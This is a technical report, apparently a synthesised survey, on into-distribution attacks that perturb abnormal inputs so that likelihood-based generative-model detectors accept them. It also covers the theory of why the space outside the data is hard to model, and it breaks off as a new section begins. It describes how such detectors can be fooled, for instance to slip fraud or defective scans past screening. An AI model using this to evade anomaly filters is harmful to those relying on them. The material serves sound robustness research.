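# Into-distribution attacks on generative models, and why it is hard to model everything outside the data

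## Generative models, likelihood scores and the two directions of attack

A generative model is a neural network that learns the probability distribution behind a set of examples, usually to produce more of them. Many can also compute how likely a given input is under that distribution. Engineers use this likelihood to filter inputs. An input with a very low likelihood probably does not resemble the training data, so the system rejects it or hands it to a person. In an into-distribution attack, the attacker starts from an input that the system should reject and changes it slightly, within a fixed limit, until its likelihood is high enough to pass the filter.

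Pope and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, carried out such an attack on a model of photographs. They started from an image of pure noise, with every colour value picked at random, which such a model rates as very unlikely. They then altered it in 100 small steps, changing each colour value by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The result still looks like noise to a person, but the model gave it a score of 4.2 bits per dimension. Lower scores mean more likely images, and real test photographs average 3.4.

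### Likelihood and its unit

If the input x is a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, it is a list of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each pixel. The model defines a density p(x), a function that is never negative and whose integral over all possible inputs equals one. A density is probability per unit of volume, so it can exceed one, and only its integral over a region gives a probability. For images, the density's values are extremely large or small, so researchers work with its logarithm, log p(x), called the log-likelihood.

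Training raises the average log-likelihood of the training examples. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai et al., 2025) shows that this amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the data distribution and the model, a measure of mismatch that becomes infinite if the model gives zero density to a region where real data occur. The objective therefore penalises a model severely for missing part of the data, but it never evaluates the model at inputs outside the data. Density there is constrained only indirectly, because total probability must equal one and so adding probability in one region means removing it from another. A spike of high density on a tiny volume uses almost no probability, so training does little to remove such spikes, and attackers search for them.

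The customary unit divides out the size of the input. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, gives the formula

bits per dimension = −log p(x) / (D · log 2)

where D is the number of values in the input. One can read the result as the number of bits that an ideal compressor built on the model would spend on each colour value. A model with no knowledge at all, which gave all 256 possible values equal chances, would spend exactly 8. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, a 2019 model called Flow++ reached 3.08, and Shen, Gan and Ling (2025), in *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start*, got down to 2.50.

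Two details of the calculation affect whether such figures can be compared across models. The first is how the model handles colour values, which are whole numbers. A continuous density fitted directly to them can have arbitrarily tall spikes at those values. The standard remedy, as Shen and colleagues explain, is to first add random noise between 0 and 1 to every value, a step called dequantization. The average log-density of the noisy values is then a lower bound on the log-probability of the original ones. The second detail is scaling, because developers often rescale their inputs. Shrinking the range from 0–256 to 0–1 multiplies the density by 256 for each dimension, and undoing this requires adding 8 bits per dimension. *StAD* (2026), a paper on fast likelihoods for diffusion models, includes this correction as an explicit offset in its formula.

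Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, trained a model on CIFAR-10 and found an average log-likelihood per dimension of −2.21 for its test photographs and −8.22 for unattacked uniform noise. They state that they work in bits, but 2.21 bits would be well below the 2.50 that Shen and colleagues reached six years later, so the figures are probably in natural-logarithm units, which convert to about 3.2 and 11.9 bits. Noise takes more than the 8 bits it would take under a model with no knowledge, because a model of photographs gives high probability to neighbouring pixels being similar, and noise breaks that pattern thousands of times per image. Pope and colleagues attacked a different model, so these figures give only a rough idea of how low 4.2 is for noise.

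### How five kinds of model supply a score

A detector needs a score for each input, and the obvious choice is the log-likelihood. Models differ in how they compute it and in whether the result is exact. Sample quality is a poor guide for choosing among them. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) showed that for high-dimensional data, the average log-likelihood and the visual quality of samples are largely independent.

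A variational autoencoder turns x into a short code z and rebuilds x from the code. Its density is an average over every possible code, which nobody can compute for a realistic network. What one can compute is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z|x) is the encoder, the part of the network that maps x to a distribution over codes, and the expectation E is over codes drawn from that distribution. The first term measures how well those codes rebuild x. The second penalizes codes that stray from the model's prior distribution over codes. Because the ELBO is a lower bound, the true log-likelihood must be at least as high as any value to which an attacker raises the ELBO, but an attacker who lowers the ELBO may not have changed the true log-likelihood, since the encoder may just have produced a bad code.

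A normalizing flow is an invertible network that maps x to a point z of the same size, and the training pulls these points towards a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) gives the resulting formula:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|

The determinant measures how much the network stretches or shrinks volume around x. The resulting likelihood is exact, which made flows popular for experiments on likelihood, including those by Pope and colleagues and by Serrà and colleagues. Flows had fallen behind in image quality, but *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports competitive results on images of up to 256 pixels a side, with models still trained end to end on likelihood.

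Autoregressive models put the values of an input in a fixed order and predict each one from those before it. The log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities the model assigns to the actual values, and it is also exact. PixelCNN++, the model used for the noise figures above, is autoregressive.

Diffusion models learn to reverse a process that gradually adds Gaussian noise to data. At time t, the noisy version of a data point x₀ is α·x₀ + σ·(noise), where σ grows relative to α, and the network learns to predict the noise. This does not give a density directly. Song and colleagues (2020) showed in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* that every such process has a deterministic counterpart, the probability flow ODE (an ordinary differential equation), which passes through the same distributions at every moment. Following it from x to pure noise while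 tracking the change of volume yields a likelihood, much as in a flow. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) points out that one trained network therefore defines two different likelihoods, one for the random process and one for the deterministic one, so an auditor should ask which of them a detector uses. The calculation is slow because the solver calls the network many times for each input. *StAD* cuts the number of calls by a factor of about four compared with the usual estimator, but shifts the CIFAR-10 average by roughly 0.02 bits per dimension. In the diffusion literature, "score" means the gradient of the log-density with respect to x, which is a vector, whereas a detector's score is a single number.

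In an energy-based model, the network outputs an energy E(x), which is low for likely inputs, and the density is exp(−E(x)) / Z. The constant Z is the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all possible inputs, which is infeasible to compute for images. A detector does not need Z. Because Z is the same for every x, −E(x) ranks inputs in the same order as the log-likelihood and has the same gradient, which is what an attacker needs. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) treats diffusion models as energy-based too, with an energy that changes with the amount of noise.

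### From a score to a detector

The simplest detector compares the score with a threshold and rejects any input that scores below it. Some papers use the opposite sign. In *PatchGuard* (2025), a system for finding defects in images, a high score marks an anomaly. Serrà and colleagues list several ways to set the threshold. One is to use a quantile of the training scores, such as the value that 99 percent of normal inputs exceed, which fixes the rate of false alarms without any examples of abnormal input. Another is to tune the threshold to a chosen error rate using labelled examples of abnormal input, though its quality then depends on those examples.

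Whether the noise image at 4.2 bits passes depends on this choice. Its score differs from the average photograph's by 0.8 bits per dimension. Over an image's 3,072 values, that adds up to about 2,500 bits, which is an enormous ratio of densities. A strict detector could catch the image, but photographs' scores vary widely, and a threshold loose enough to accept detailed photographs may also accept the attacked noise.

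Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to judge a score without choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen normal input gets a more normal score than a randomly chosen outside input. A perfect detector reaches 100% and guessing gives 50%. In the experiments of Serrà and colleagues, plain likelihood separated CIFAR-10 from unattacked uniform noise with an AUROC of 100% for both models they tried. Held-out CIFAR-10 photographs, which a detector should not be able to tell from the training set, scored 56% and 51%. Likelihood does less well on other kinds of outside input, even without an attack, and *Machine Learning* (2025), a review written for particle physicists, warns that even a perfect density estimate does not guarantee good detection.

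### Small changes and how to search for them

We would learn nothing from an attack without a limit, since the attacker could replace the noise with a photograph. Researchers therefore write the attacked input as x + δ and require the size of δ, in some stated norm, to stay below a radius ε, called the perturbation budget. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute entry of δ, so every value may change by up to ε. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, so the attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation in a few pixels or spread it thinly over all of them.

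The standard search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD (ascent, when the aim is to raise the score). It assumes a white-box attacker, who has the model and can compute gradients through it. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes the usual version. At each step, the attacker computes how the score changes with each value of the input, moves every value by a small fixed amount in the favourable direction, and then pulls back any change that exceeds the budget or the valid range of colours. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, takes only one such step.

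A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions shows how a small perturbation can raise the density so much. An input whose every value is 3 lies well out in the tail. Up to a constant, log p(x) is minus half the sum of the squared values. If the attacker moves each value from 3 to 2.9, each change adds (9 − 8.41)/2 = 0.295 to log p(x). Together they add about 906, so the density grows by a factor of e⁹⁰⁶ although the input has not visibly changed. For any smooth density, the gain in log p(x) from a small L∞ budget ε is roughly ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient of log p(x), and in an image that sum has thousands of terms.

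### The two attacks

Condessa and Kolter (2020), in *Provably robust deep generative models*, give the two directions of attack as a pair of optimisation problems:

Out-of-distribution attack: minimise log p(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, for x in the data.

Into-distribution attack: maximise log p(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, for x outside the data.

The paper describes the altered input in the second attack as one that "no longer appears to belong" to the distribution. This must be a slip, because maximising the likelihood can only make an input look more as if it belonged, which is how the paper's conclusion describes it.

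Papers name these attacks inconsistently. Condessa and Kolter name an attack after where the input ends up. Pope and colleagues use the two names the other way round, so an "out-of-distribution attack" in their paper starts with an input from outside the distribution and raises its likelihood. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) instead uses PGD-min and PGD-max, whose meaning depends on whether a high score stands for a normal or an abnormal input. This report uses Condessa and Kolter's names throughout. With an unfamiliar paper, it is safest to ignore the label and check where x comes from and whether the attack raises or lowers its likelihood.

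Both attacks were described before they were named. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) noted in *WAIC, but Why?* that FGSM can give an input from outside the data distribution an extremely high likelihood, and that running it in reverse gives a normal input a low likelihood with no visible change. They also state an assumption on which the formulas depend: an input from outside the distribution should still count as outside after any change within the budget. This is clearly true of noise altered by 3 percent. With a large enough budget, however, the attacker could replace the noise with an actual photograph, and the high likelihood would then be correct.

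Choi and colleagues also noticed a problem with an earlier proposal for protecting image classifiers, which was to "purify" each input by nudging it towards higher likelihood with gradient ascent before classifying it. This may help if someone has tampered with a photograph, but if the input came from outside the distribution, the defender is carrying out an into-distribution attack.

### Who would want to

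The people with a motive to attack are those who need something abnormal to go unnoticed. Choi and colleagues name credit card fraud and patient monitoring as uses of anomaly detection, *PatchGuard* names medical diagnostics and industrial monitoring, and Pope and colleagues cite medical imaging as one motivation for their work. A fraudster wants a stolen card's purchases to look like its owner's. In a factory or a hospital, the harm comes from a defective part or a diseased scan that the system accepts as normal. The reverse attack produces false alarms, which are a nuisance and can wear down the people who check them, but it does not let abnormal items through.

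Choi and colleagues point out that in practice nothing restricts an adversary to small changes, and a person who can submit any image has no need to start from noise. The budget makes most sense when the attacker has to preserve something. For example, the fraudulent payment must still move the money, and the altered scan must still pass for the same patient's scan.

### Why Condessa and Kolter left the second attack alone

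Condessa and Kolter defined both attacks, then built a variational autoencoder with provable protection against the first and left the second, the into-distribution attack, to future work. Their two reasons don't concern the difficulty of carrying out the attack, which for any single x is PGD with the sign flipped.

The first reason is that a distribution of all samples outside the data is hard to capture. To harden a model against the out-of-distribution attack, one finds the lowest log p(x + δ) within the budget for each training example and trains the model to raise the average of these values. This requires only the existing training set. The same method for the into-distribution attack would find the highest log p(x + δ) that an attacker can reach from each x outside the data, and train the model to lower the average. But nobody has a dataset of all such x, and nobody has specified how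 often each kind should appear in it. Proofs have the same limitation, because a guarantee computed for one noise image covers only the neighbourhood of that image.

Their second reason comes from classifiers. Even robust classifiers, which are trained so that no small change to a familiar image alters the answer, misclassify images unlike any they were trained on. Robust training controls a network's behaviour near its training examples but leaves its behaviour far from them more or less to chance, and the into-distribution attack begins far from them. This argument is weaker than the first, because the networks that failed had never trained on inputs from outside the data, and a detector could in principle train on some.

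## Deciding which inputs count as outside the distribution

Condessa and Kolter put off the into-distribution attack partly because they saw no way to capture the complement, the set of all inputs outside the data distribution. Even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255, so there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images, or about 10⁷³⁹⁸. A coarse sample could split each number's range into a dark half and a bright half and include one image for every combination, but it would still need 2³⁰⁷² images, or about 10⁹²⁵. Developers who train detectors on outside images use tens of millions of them, which cover only about one in 10⁹¹⁷ of these combinations.

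Almost all possible images are outside the distribution. At 2.50 bits per dimension, the figure that Shen and colleagues reached, a compressor would need 7,680 bits for an average photograph. This suggests that the model treats about 2⁷⁶⁸⁰ images, or 10²³¹², as plausible, which is a fraction of about 10⁻⁵⁰⁸⁶ of all images. Images drawn at random from the rest will therefore be noise every time, and likelihood alone already separates noise from photographs when nobody attacks. But a detector trained on animals and vehicles also has to reject a photograph of a house number, which random draws will never produce.

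Image classifiers learn well from tens of thousands of photographs despite facing the same 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible inputs, so the size of the space does not by itself make learning impossible. They succeed because the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, which means a classifier can be wrong on almost all possible inputs and still score well. The complement has no shared source of training and test examples, and an attacker may start anywhere in it, including far from every training example.

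### The densest region depends on the coordinates

The builder of a detector must first decide which region counts as normal. A common requirement is that it hold most of the data's probability, say 95 percent. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that infinitely many regions meet this requirement. For a standard Gaussian in one dimension, the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 holds 95 percent, and so does everything above −1.64. So does the whole line except the strip from −0.063 to 0.063, although that choice would make 0, the point of highest density, an outlier.

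The usual choice is the smallest such region. El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010), in *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, call this minimum volume estimation and note that it amounts to rejecting the inputs with the lowest density. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) describe estimating a region of high density as the standard approach when no labelled examples of abnormal inputs are available. But which region has the smallest volume depends on the coordinates used to record the data.

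The change-of-variables formula, which normalizing flows use to compute likelihoods, shows how. If f is a smooth invertible map and one records f(x) in place of x, the density at the same input becomes

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

Where f spreads inputs apart, the density falls, and where it pushes them together, the density rises.

Suppose a detector looks at a single brightness value x between 0 and 1, and bright values are more common, with density p(x) = 2x. Rejecting the least dense 5 percent means rejecting everything darker than 0.22. If the detector records x² instead, the derivative is 2x, so the new density is 2x/(2x) = 1 everywhere and gives no reason to reject one value before another. If it records x⁴, the derivative is 4x³ and the density becomes 1/(2x²), which is highest for dark values, so the same rule rejects everything with x above 0.97. The objects and their frequencies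 are the same in all three cases. A screen applies a similar map when it turns a stored colour value into light, roughly squaring the value.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that both effects occur in any number of dimensions, even if the detector uses the true density. To make a density uniform, they replace the first coordinate with its cumulative probability, then the second with its cumulative probability given the first, and so on. The transformed data is uniform over a unit cube, so every input in the cube has density 1. A density threshold cannot separate these inputs, and neither can typicality tests, which check whether an input's log-density is close to the average.

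To impose any desired ranking, they change only the last coordinate. Let s(x) be any continuous positive score that stays above some positive number. The new last coordinate is

z_D = ∫₀^{x_D} p(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) / s(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) dt

and all the others stay as they were. The determinant of this map is p(x)/s(x), so the density in the new coordinates is p(x) divided by p(x)/s(x), which is s(x). If p is bounded, the choice s = 1/p reverses the ranking completely. Le Lan and Dinh also suggest setting s to 0.1 on some ball of perfectly normal inputs and to 1 elsewhere, which makes a density detector reject that ball and accept the true outliers.

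Fixing the distribution in advance, as a flow does when it maps the data to a standard Gaussian, does not avoid this problem in two or more dimensions. For any two inputs, Le Lan and Dinh construct a map that leaves the overall distribution unchanged but exchanges the densities of the two. They first make the distribution uniform, then rotate a small ball around the midpoint between the inputs. The rotation is 180 degrees at the inputs' distance from the midpoint, so they swap places, and it fades to zero at the ball's edge. Because the rotation preserves volume, the distribution stays uniform, and undoing the first step restores the Gaussian. The results of a detector that scores inputs only by their distance from the center of a flow's Gaussian space therefore depend on which of many equally good maps training happened to find.

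They also give an example in ordinary colour space. They generate 15,625 pixels. Nearly all are random near-black shades, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. (The paper prints the share of white as 1001⁻³, but its equal densities require 1/1001.) A person would see white specks on black and call the white pixels anomalies. But the near-black pixels spread over a colour volume of 1,000 and the white ones over a volume of 1, so both have a density of about 0.001. The grey pixels have a density of 0.0001, so a density detector rejects only them.

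#### How much this matters for real coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh base their criticism on the principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, a detector's result for an object should not depend on which invertible representation of the object it receives. Classification satisfies this principle because each training label stays with its object under any such encoding. The principle may not carry over to anomaly detection, where the detector has no labels for anomalies and must get its notion of similarity from somewhere else. Pixel coordinates provide a useful one, since images with nearly equal pixel values look alike. The map that reverses the ranking is built from the desired score, so only someone who already knows which inputs to misjudge can construct it. Le Lan and Dinh also concede that people rarely design input features to defeat density methods.

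They answer that the coordinates in use also come from choices unrelated to anomalies. Engineers tune camera sensors for particular tasks, and image datasets are downsampled arbitrarily. Learning a compact representation that keeps only the relevant features does not help either, since one can stretch each of its axes too. Density in pixel space may still work, but their theorems show that any success is partly due to the pixel space, and that a better density model cannot make up for coordinates that do not suit the task.

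Le Lan and Dinh's proofs also assume continuous inputs, but a stored image is a list of whole numbers. Relabelling a finite set of images cannot change the probability of any of them, so the determinant trick has no direct counterpart. However, Le Lan and Dinh note that the choice of which inputs to treat as identical plays the same role. For example, halving the number of brightness levels merges images and adds their probabilities, which may change how the images rank.

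An attack budget depends on coordinates in the same way. A limit of 8 colour values treats a step from 10 to 18 as equal to a step from 200 to 208. Squaring the values first makes the second step about fifteen times as large as the first. An auditor who states the budget in colour values therefore already accepts that distances between colour values mean something, and can accept this for the density too without inconsistency.

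Le Lan and Dinh recommend stating the prior knowledge explicitly. One way is to score an input by the ratio of two densities, p(x)/p_background(x), where the background distribution describes how anomalies are expected to look. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same determinant, so the ratio does not change. Scoring by p(x) alone is the special case where the background is uniform, which for images means noise. But to use the ratio, the builder has to specify a distribution over everything outside the data, and nobody has one.

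### What a detector can learn from normal data alone

A builder who has no such distribution might try to learn the boundary from normal examples alone. Learning theorists have studied when this can work. The learner receives training samples from a distribution of normal inputs. At test time, a share α of the inputs comes from a second, outside distribution, from which it has no training samples, and it has to tell the two apart. Its error is the share of test inputs it misclassifies. The learner is given a list of possible pairs of normal and outside distributions, but not which pair the inputs come from. The problem is learnable if, for every pair on the list, the learner's error approaches the best achievable error as the number of training samples grows.

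*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024; extended from a 2022 conference paper) proves that this is impossible if the list contains all pairs, because the two distributions in a pair can overlap. If an input can come from either distribution, the best decision on it depends on how common outside inputs are, and normal samples contain no information about that.

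Suppose the two distributions have disjoint supports, meaning that no input can come from both. A perfect detector then exists for every such pair, but Fang and colleagues show that the problem can still be unlearnable. They prove that it is unlearnable if the family of detectors has a finite VC dimension, some detector in the family accepts infinitely many inputs, and for each input some detector rejects it. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way, and ordinary classification is learnable when it is finite. For fully connected neural networks, and for several common scores computed from them, they also prove that a large enough network can learn the problem if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

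Although the number of possible digital images is finite, a second theorem of theirs still rules out learning in practice. The theorem concerns AUROC and applies whenever the number of possible inputs is at least (28d + 14)·log(14d + 7), where d is the VC dimension of the comparisons that the family's scores can make between two inputs. With 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images, d would have to exceed roughly 10⁷³⁹² for the theorem not to apply. A network's VC dimension grows roughly with its number of weights times its number of layers, so no network that anyone could build comes near this.

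In these theorems, a detector must succeed on every pair of distributions, including absurd ones in which the normal images are a random scatter of noise patterns. Fang and colleagues conclude that "we should not expect a universally working" detector and look for restricted lists of pairs on which learning works. One restriction requires the density of an equal mixture of normal and outside inputs to stay between 1/b and b for some constant b. The two together then fill the space fairly evenly, and the outside inputs cannot be concentrated in a tiny region. This condition is reasonable for accidents but poor for attacks, because an attacker who finds one input that passes will submit it repeatedly, which concentrates the outside distribution on that input.

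*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) obtains more positive results by distinguishing two kinds of learnability. Under uniform learnability, the number of samples sufficient for a given error and confidence can be stated in advance, and it holds for every pair on the list. Under non-uniform learnability, the learner draws samples until it has enough, and it is certain to stop eventually, but nobody can say beforehand when. An auditor would prefer uniform learnability because it lets a builder promise in advance that, say, a million examples will be enough.

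#### Why disjoint supports are not enough

Even the weaker kind is impossible if the only assumption is that the supports are disjoint. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that every learner has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) on some pair of distributions, where α is the share of test inputs that come from outside. If half do, the error is at least 25 percent.

Their proof uses numbers between 0 and 1. In the first case, normal data are uniform on this interval. In the second, a tiny gap of width w contains no normal data, and all outside inputs sit at a single point y inside the gap. After M samples, the chance that none has fallen into a given stretch of width w is at least 1 − Mw, so if the gap is narrow enough, the learner almost never has evidence of which case it faces. To keep its expected error at or below λ in the second case, it can accept y with probability at most λ/α. But y could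 have been anywhere, so on average the learner can accept at most a share λ/α of the whole interval. In the first case, it then wrongly rejects at least a share 1 − λ/α of the normal data. Hence λ ≥ (1 − α)(1 − λ/α), which simplifies to λ ≥ α(1 − α).

The example also disproves a conjecture from the 2022 version of Fang and colleagues' work that a finite VC dimension suffices whenever the family contains a detector that does well on both kinds of error. Each detector in the example accepts every point in the interval except one, and the family's VC dimension is 1.

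#### A known gap and the union of balls

If the supports of the normal and outside distributions are more than a known distance τ apart, no outside input can lie within τ of a normal training example. A detector can therefore accept exactly the points in the balls of radius τ around the training examples. El-Yaniv and Nisenson trace this way of estimating a support to Devroye and Wise in 1980. The detector never accepts an outside input, no matter how few examples it has. Its only errors are false alarms on normal inputs more than τ from every training example.

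To bound the false alarms, Garov and Chaudhuri assume that no two normal inputs are more than R apart. They show that M cubes of side τ/√n can cover the normal region, where n is the number of dimensions and M is less than (2√n·R/τ)ⁿ. The diagonal of each cube is τ, so a single training example anywhere in a cube makes the detector accept all of it. If the builder will tolerate a false alarm rate of η, cubes that each hold less than η/M of the probability can go without training examples, because together they hold less than η. Each remaining cube holds at least η/M, so the chance that N samples all miss it is at most exp(−ηN/M). About (M/η)·log(M/η) samples are therefore enough to hit all the remaining cubes with high probability.

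Garov and Chaudhuri prove a no-free-lunch theorem that shows why the distance limit R matters. Suppose there are 3N separate locations, 2N normal and N outside, with probability spread evenly within each group. After N samples, the learner has seen at most half of the normal locations and cannot tell the rest from the outside ones. If it accepts all the unseen locations, it misses every outside input, and if it rejects them all, it turns away at least half of the normal inputs. For some choice of which locations are normal, its expected error is at least the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2. With a gap τ but no limit on distance, any number of such locations can fit, so no fixed N is enough, although the union of balls still learns non-uniformly.

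A smoothness assumption can replace the gap. A density f is Hölder continuous if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C·|x − y|^γ for fixed constants C and γ, so it cannot jump. If the outside distribution has such a density and its support is disjoint from the normal one, its density is zero on the normal region and small nearby. Small enough balls around the training examples then contain little of the outside distribution's probability. If instead the normal density is smooth, it must fall gradually to zero before it reaches the outside region, and the learner can accept only places with many training examples. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider convex normal regions, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. Their results below all assume disjoint supports.

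| Further assumption | Learnable with enough samples? | Can one say in advance how many? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Known gap τ | Yes | Only if the normal region has a known maximum size |
| Smooth normal or outside density, constants known | Yes | Only if the normal region has a known maximum size |
| Convex normal region, two or more dimensions | No | No |
| Convex normal region, and normal data have a density | Yes | No, even if the size is known |

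### The union of balls under attack

Garov and Chaudhuri do not consider attackers. The calculations here extend their argument to an into-distribution attack and do not come from their paper.

Suppose an attacker can move an outside input by up to ε, measured in the same norm as the gap. The detector rejects an outside input at a distance of 1.05τ from the nearest training example, but an attacker with ε = 0.1τ can move it to a distance of 0.95τ, where the detector accepts it. The attacker can do this with any outside input within τ + ε of a training example. The detector is therefore no longer guaranteed to reject every outside input, although neither the data nor the detector has changed.

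The repair is to shrink the balls. All outside inputs start more than τ from the normal region, so after the attack they are still more than τ − ε away. Balls of radius τ − ε restore the guarantee. With the same training set, smaller balls reject more normal inputs, and to get the false alarms back down the builder needs more examples. In the proof, the cubes shrink to a side of (τ − ε)/√n, and the bound on their number grows by a factor of

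(τ / (τ − ε))ⁿ

The required number of samples grows by slightly more than this. For images with 3,072 values, a budget of 1 percent of the gap multiplies the bound by about 26 trillion. At 10 percent, the factor is more than 10¹⁴⁰. At half the gap, it is 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, which is also the number of cells given at the start of this section. When ε reaches τ, the balls shrink to single points. A larger budget could violate Choi and colleagues' assumption that an outside input still counts as outside after any permitted change.

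These factors apply to an upper bound that is already useless for images. If the normal region is ten times as wide as the gap, the bound allows for about 10⁹³⁵³ cubes, more than the number of possible images. Garov and Chaudhuri call their sample size polynomial, but it is polynomial only when the number of dimensions is fixed. Real photographs probably need far fewer cubes, because they do not vary in 3,072 independent ways. If they varied in only 30, the growth factor would be roughly (τ/(τ − ε))³⁰. A budget of 10 percent of the gap would then require about 24 times as many examples, which is feasible, but a budget of half the gap would require an infeasible increase of about a billion times. The number of extra examples needed for robustness therefore depends mostly on the effective dimension of the data and the ratio of ε to τ, and builders rarely know either.

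A detector may also have to resist the reverse attack, in which someone moves a normal input by up to ε to set off a false alarm. It must then accept everything within ε of the normal region and reject everything more than τ − ε away from it, which is possible only if τ is greater than 2ε. In the proof, the diagonal of the cubes has to shrink to τ − 2ε, because protecting against both attacks narrows the gap by twice as much as protecting against one.

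Smoothness also gives some protection. The normal density is zero at every outside input, so if it is Hölder continuous, it is at most C·ε^γ at any point the attacker can reach. A detector that knew the density could accept only inputs above this level, and no attack within the budget would succeed. It would also falsely reject normal inputs at or below this level, but their total probability is at most C·ε^γ times the volume of the normal region. Smoothness of the outside density protects less. It limits how many outside inputs start close to the normal region, but an attacker can choose to start from one of those few.

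Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a trained network's internal features often have a gap between normal and outside inputs, even when the raw inputs have none. Many practical detectors rely on this gap and measure distances between features. But the attacker's budget applies to the raw input. If the network can stretch a small change by a factor of up to L, a budget of ε in pixels becomes a budget of up to L·ε in feature space, which can shrink a feature gap of τ to τ − L·ε. A network may separate normal and outside inputs widely by stretching small differences, in which case τ and L grow together.

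### One-class learning as a game

Garov and Chaudhuri note that their theorems concern the worst pair of distributions, whereas nobody chooses the distributions in an ordinary benchmark to defeat the detector. They hope that an average-case analysis would give more positive results. An auditor worried about attacks could not rely on such results, because an attacker would choose a distribution to defeat the detector.

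El-Yaniv and Nisenson had already treated the problem as a game against such an adversary in *Optimal Single-Class Classification Strategies* (2006). They set aside the difficulty of learning by assuming that the detector has the exact normal distribution P. There are finitely many possible events, each with a positive probability under P. The detector's rule sets how often it rejects each event, subject to a limit on false alarms, say 5 percent. The adversary, who knows P and the rule, then chooses a distribution Q from which the outside inputs come.

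If the adversary may choose any Q, no detector can do better than rejecting inputs at random. A deterministic rule must accept some event, and the adversary can produce that event every time, so the detector misses every outside input. The best alternative is to reject every input with the same 5 percent probability, which still misses 95 percent of outside inputs. More data would not help, because the detector already knows P perfectly.

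El-Yaniv and Nisenson found no formal justification in the literature for rejecting the least likely inputs, so they supplied one, with conditions. Rejecting the least likely inputs is the best deterministic rule in the worst case if the adversary is free enough to shift probability towards rarer events and to swap events that are equally likely under P. Otherwise, another rule can be better. In one of their examples, three events have probabilities of 0.06, 0.09 and 0.85 under P. The detector may raise false alarms on at most 10 percent of normal inputs, so it can reject either of the first two events but not both. If the adversary produces the events with probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97, the detector catches twice as many outside inputs by rejecting the second event, although the first is rarer among normal inputs.

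Their longer paper of 2010 explains the reason by comparing the detector to an investor whose budget is the permitted rate of false alarms. Rejecting event i uses up pᵢ of the budget, its probability under normal data, and catches a share qᵢ of the outside inputs. A detector that knew every qᵢ would reject the events with the highest qᵢ/pᵢ, which is the inverse of Le Lan and Dinh's density ratio. But the detector has to choose before the adversary sets the qᵢ. Rejecting the least probable events is sensible only if they are at least as likely as other events to have a high qᵢ, and El-Yaniv and Nisenson doubt that this holds when the adversary is an intruder. A sophisticated intruder would watch legitimate users for a while and then imitate their most common behaviour. The into-distribution attack also pushes inputs towards high likelihood, so it directly undermines the same assumption.

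In the 2006 paper, El-Yaniv and Nisenson also prove that, under the conditions that favour low-density rejection, it is equivalent to distinguishing P from a uniform distribution over all events. They suggest drawing artificial outside examples uniformly and training an ordinary two-class classifier to tell them from the data. This is practical when each input consists of a handful of measurements. But if the inputs are images, all the artificial examples would be noise, and the classifier would never be trained on the photographs and near misses that it most needs to reject. Builders therefore use auxiliary datasets of real images to represent what lies outside the distribution.

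To make the game winnable, El-Yaniv and Nisenson restrict the adversary to distributions that are sufficiently different from P. They require the KL divergence of Q from P, the sum of qᵢ·log(qᵢ/pᵢ), to be at least some number Λ. With the reverse divergence, the sum of pᵢ·log(pᵢ/qᵢ), the adversary could have met any requirement by almost never playing one of the normal events and otherwise behaving as before. Under their restriction, the adversary's best strategy uses at most two events, and a linear program finds the detector's best reply. They computed the outcome for random distributions over 50 events, with false alarms limited to 5 percent. Deterministic and randomised rules both did badly when Λ was small. As Λ grew, the randomised rule made clearly fewer errors than the deterministic one, until Λ was large enough for the advantage to disappear.

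This restriction has little effect for images. An adversary who always submits the same event of probability p has a divergence of log(1/p), so a requirement of at least 3 bits rules out this strategy only for events more probable than one in eight. An average photograph at 2.50 bits per dimension has a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so the adversary could submit that one photograph every time and satisfy any requirement up to 7,680 bits. In the into-distribution attack, the adversary must instead start from outside the data and change the input by at most ε. This restriction is not definite until someone specifies which starting inputs are allowed. The guarantee for the union of balls covers only starting inputs that are more than τ from the normal region.

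## Choosing a score: where likelihood misleads before any attack

An attacker needs an into-distribution attack only if the detector would reject the original input. A detector that scores inputs by plain likelihood accepts many unmodified inputs from outside the data distribution, and it scores some kinds as more normal than its own training data.

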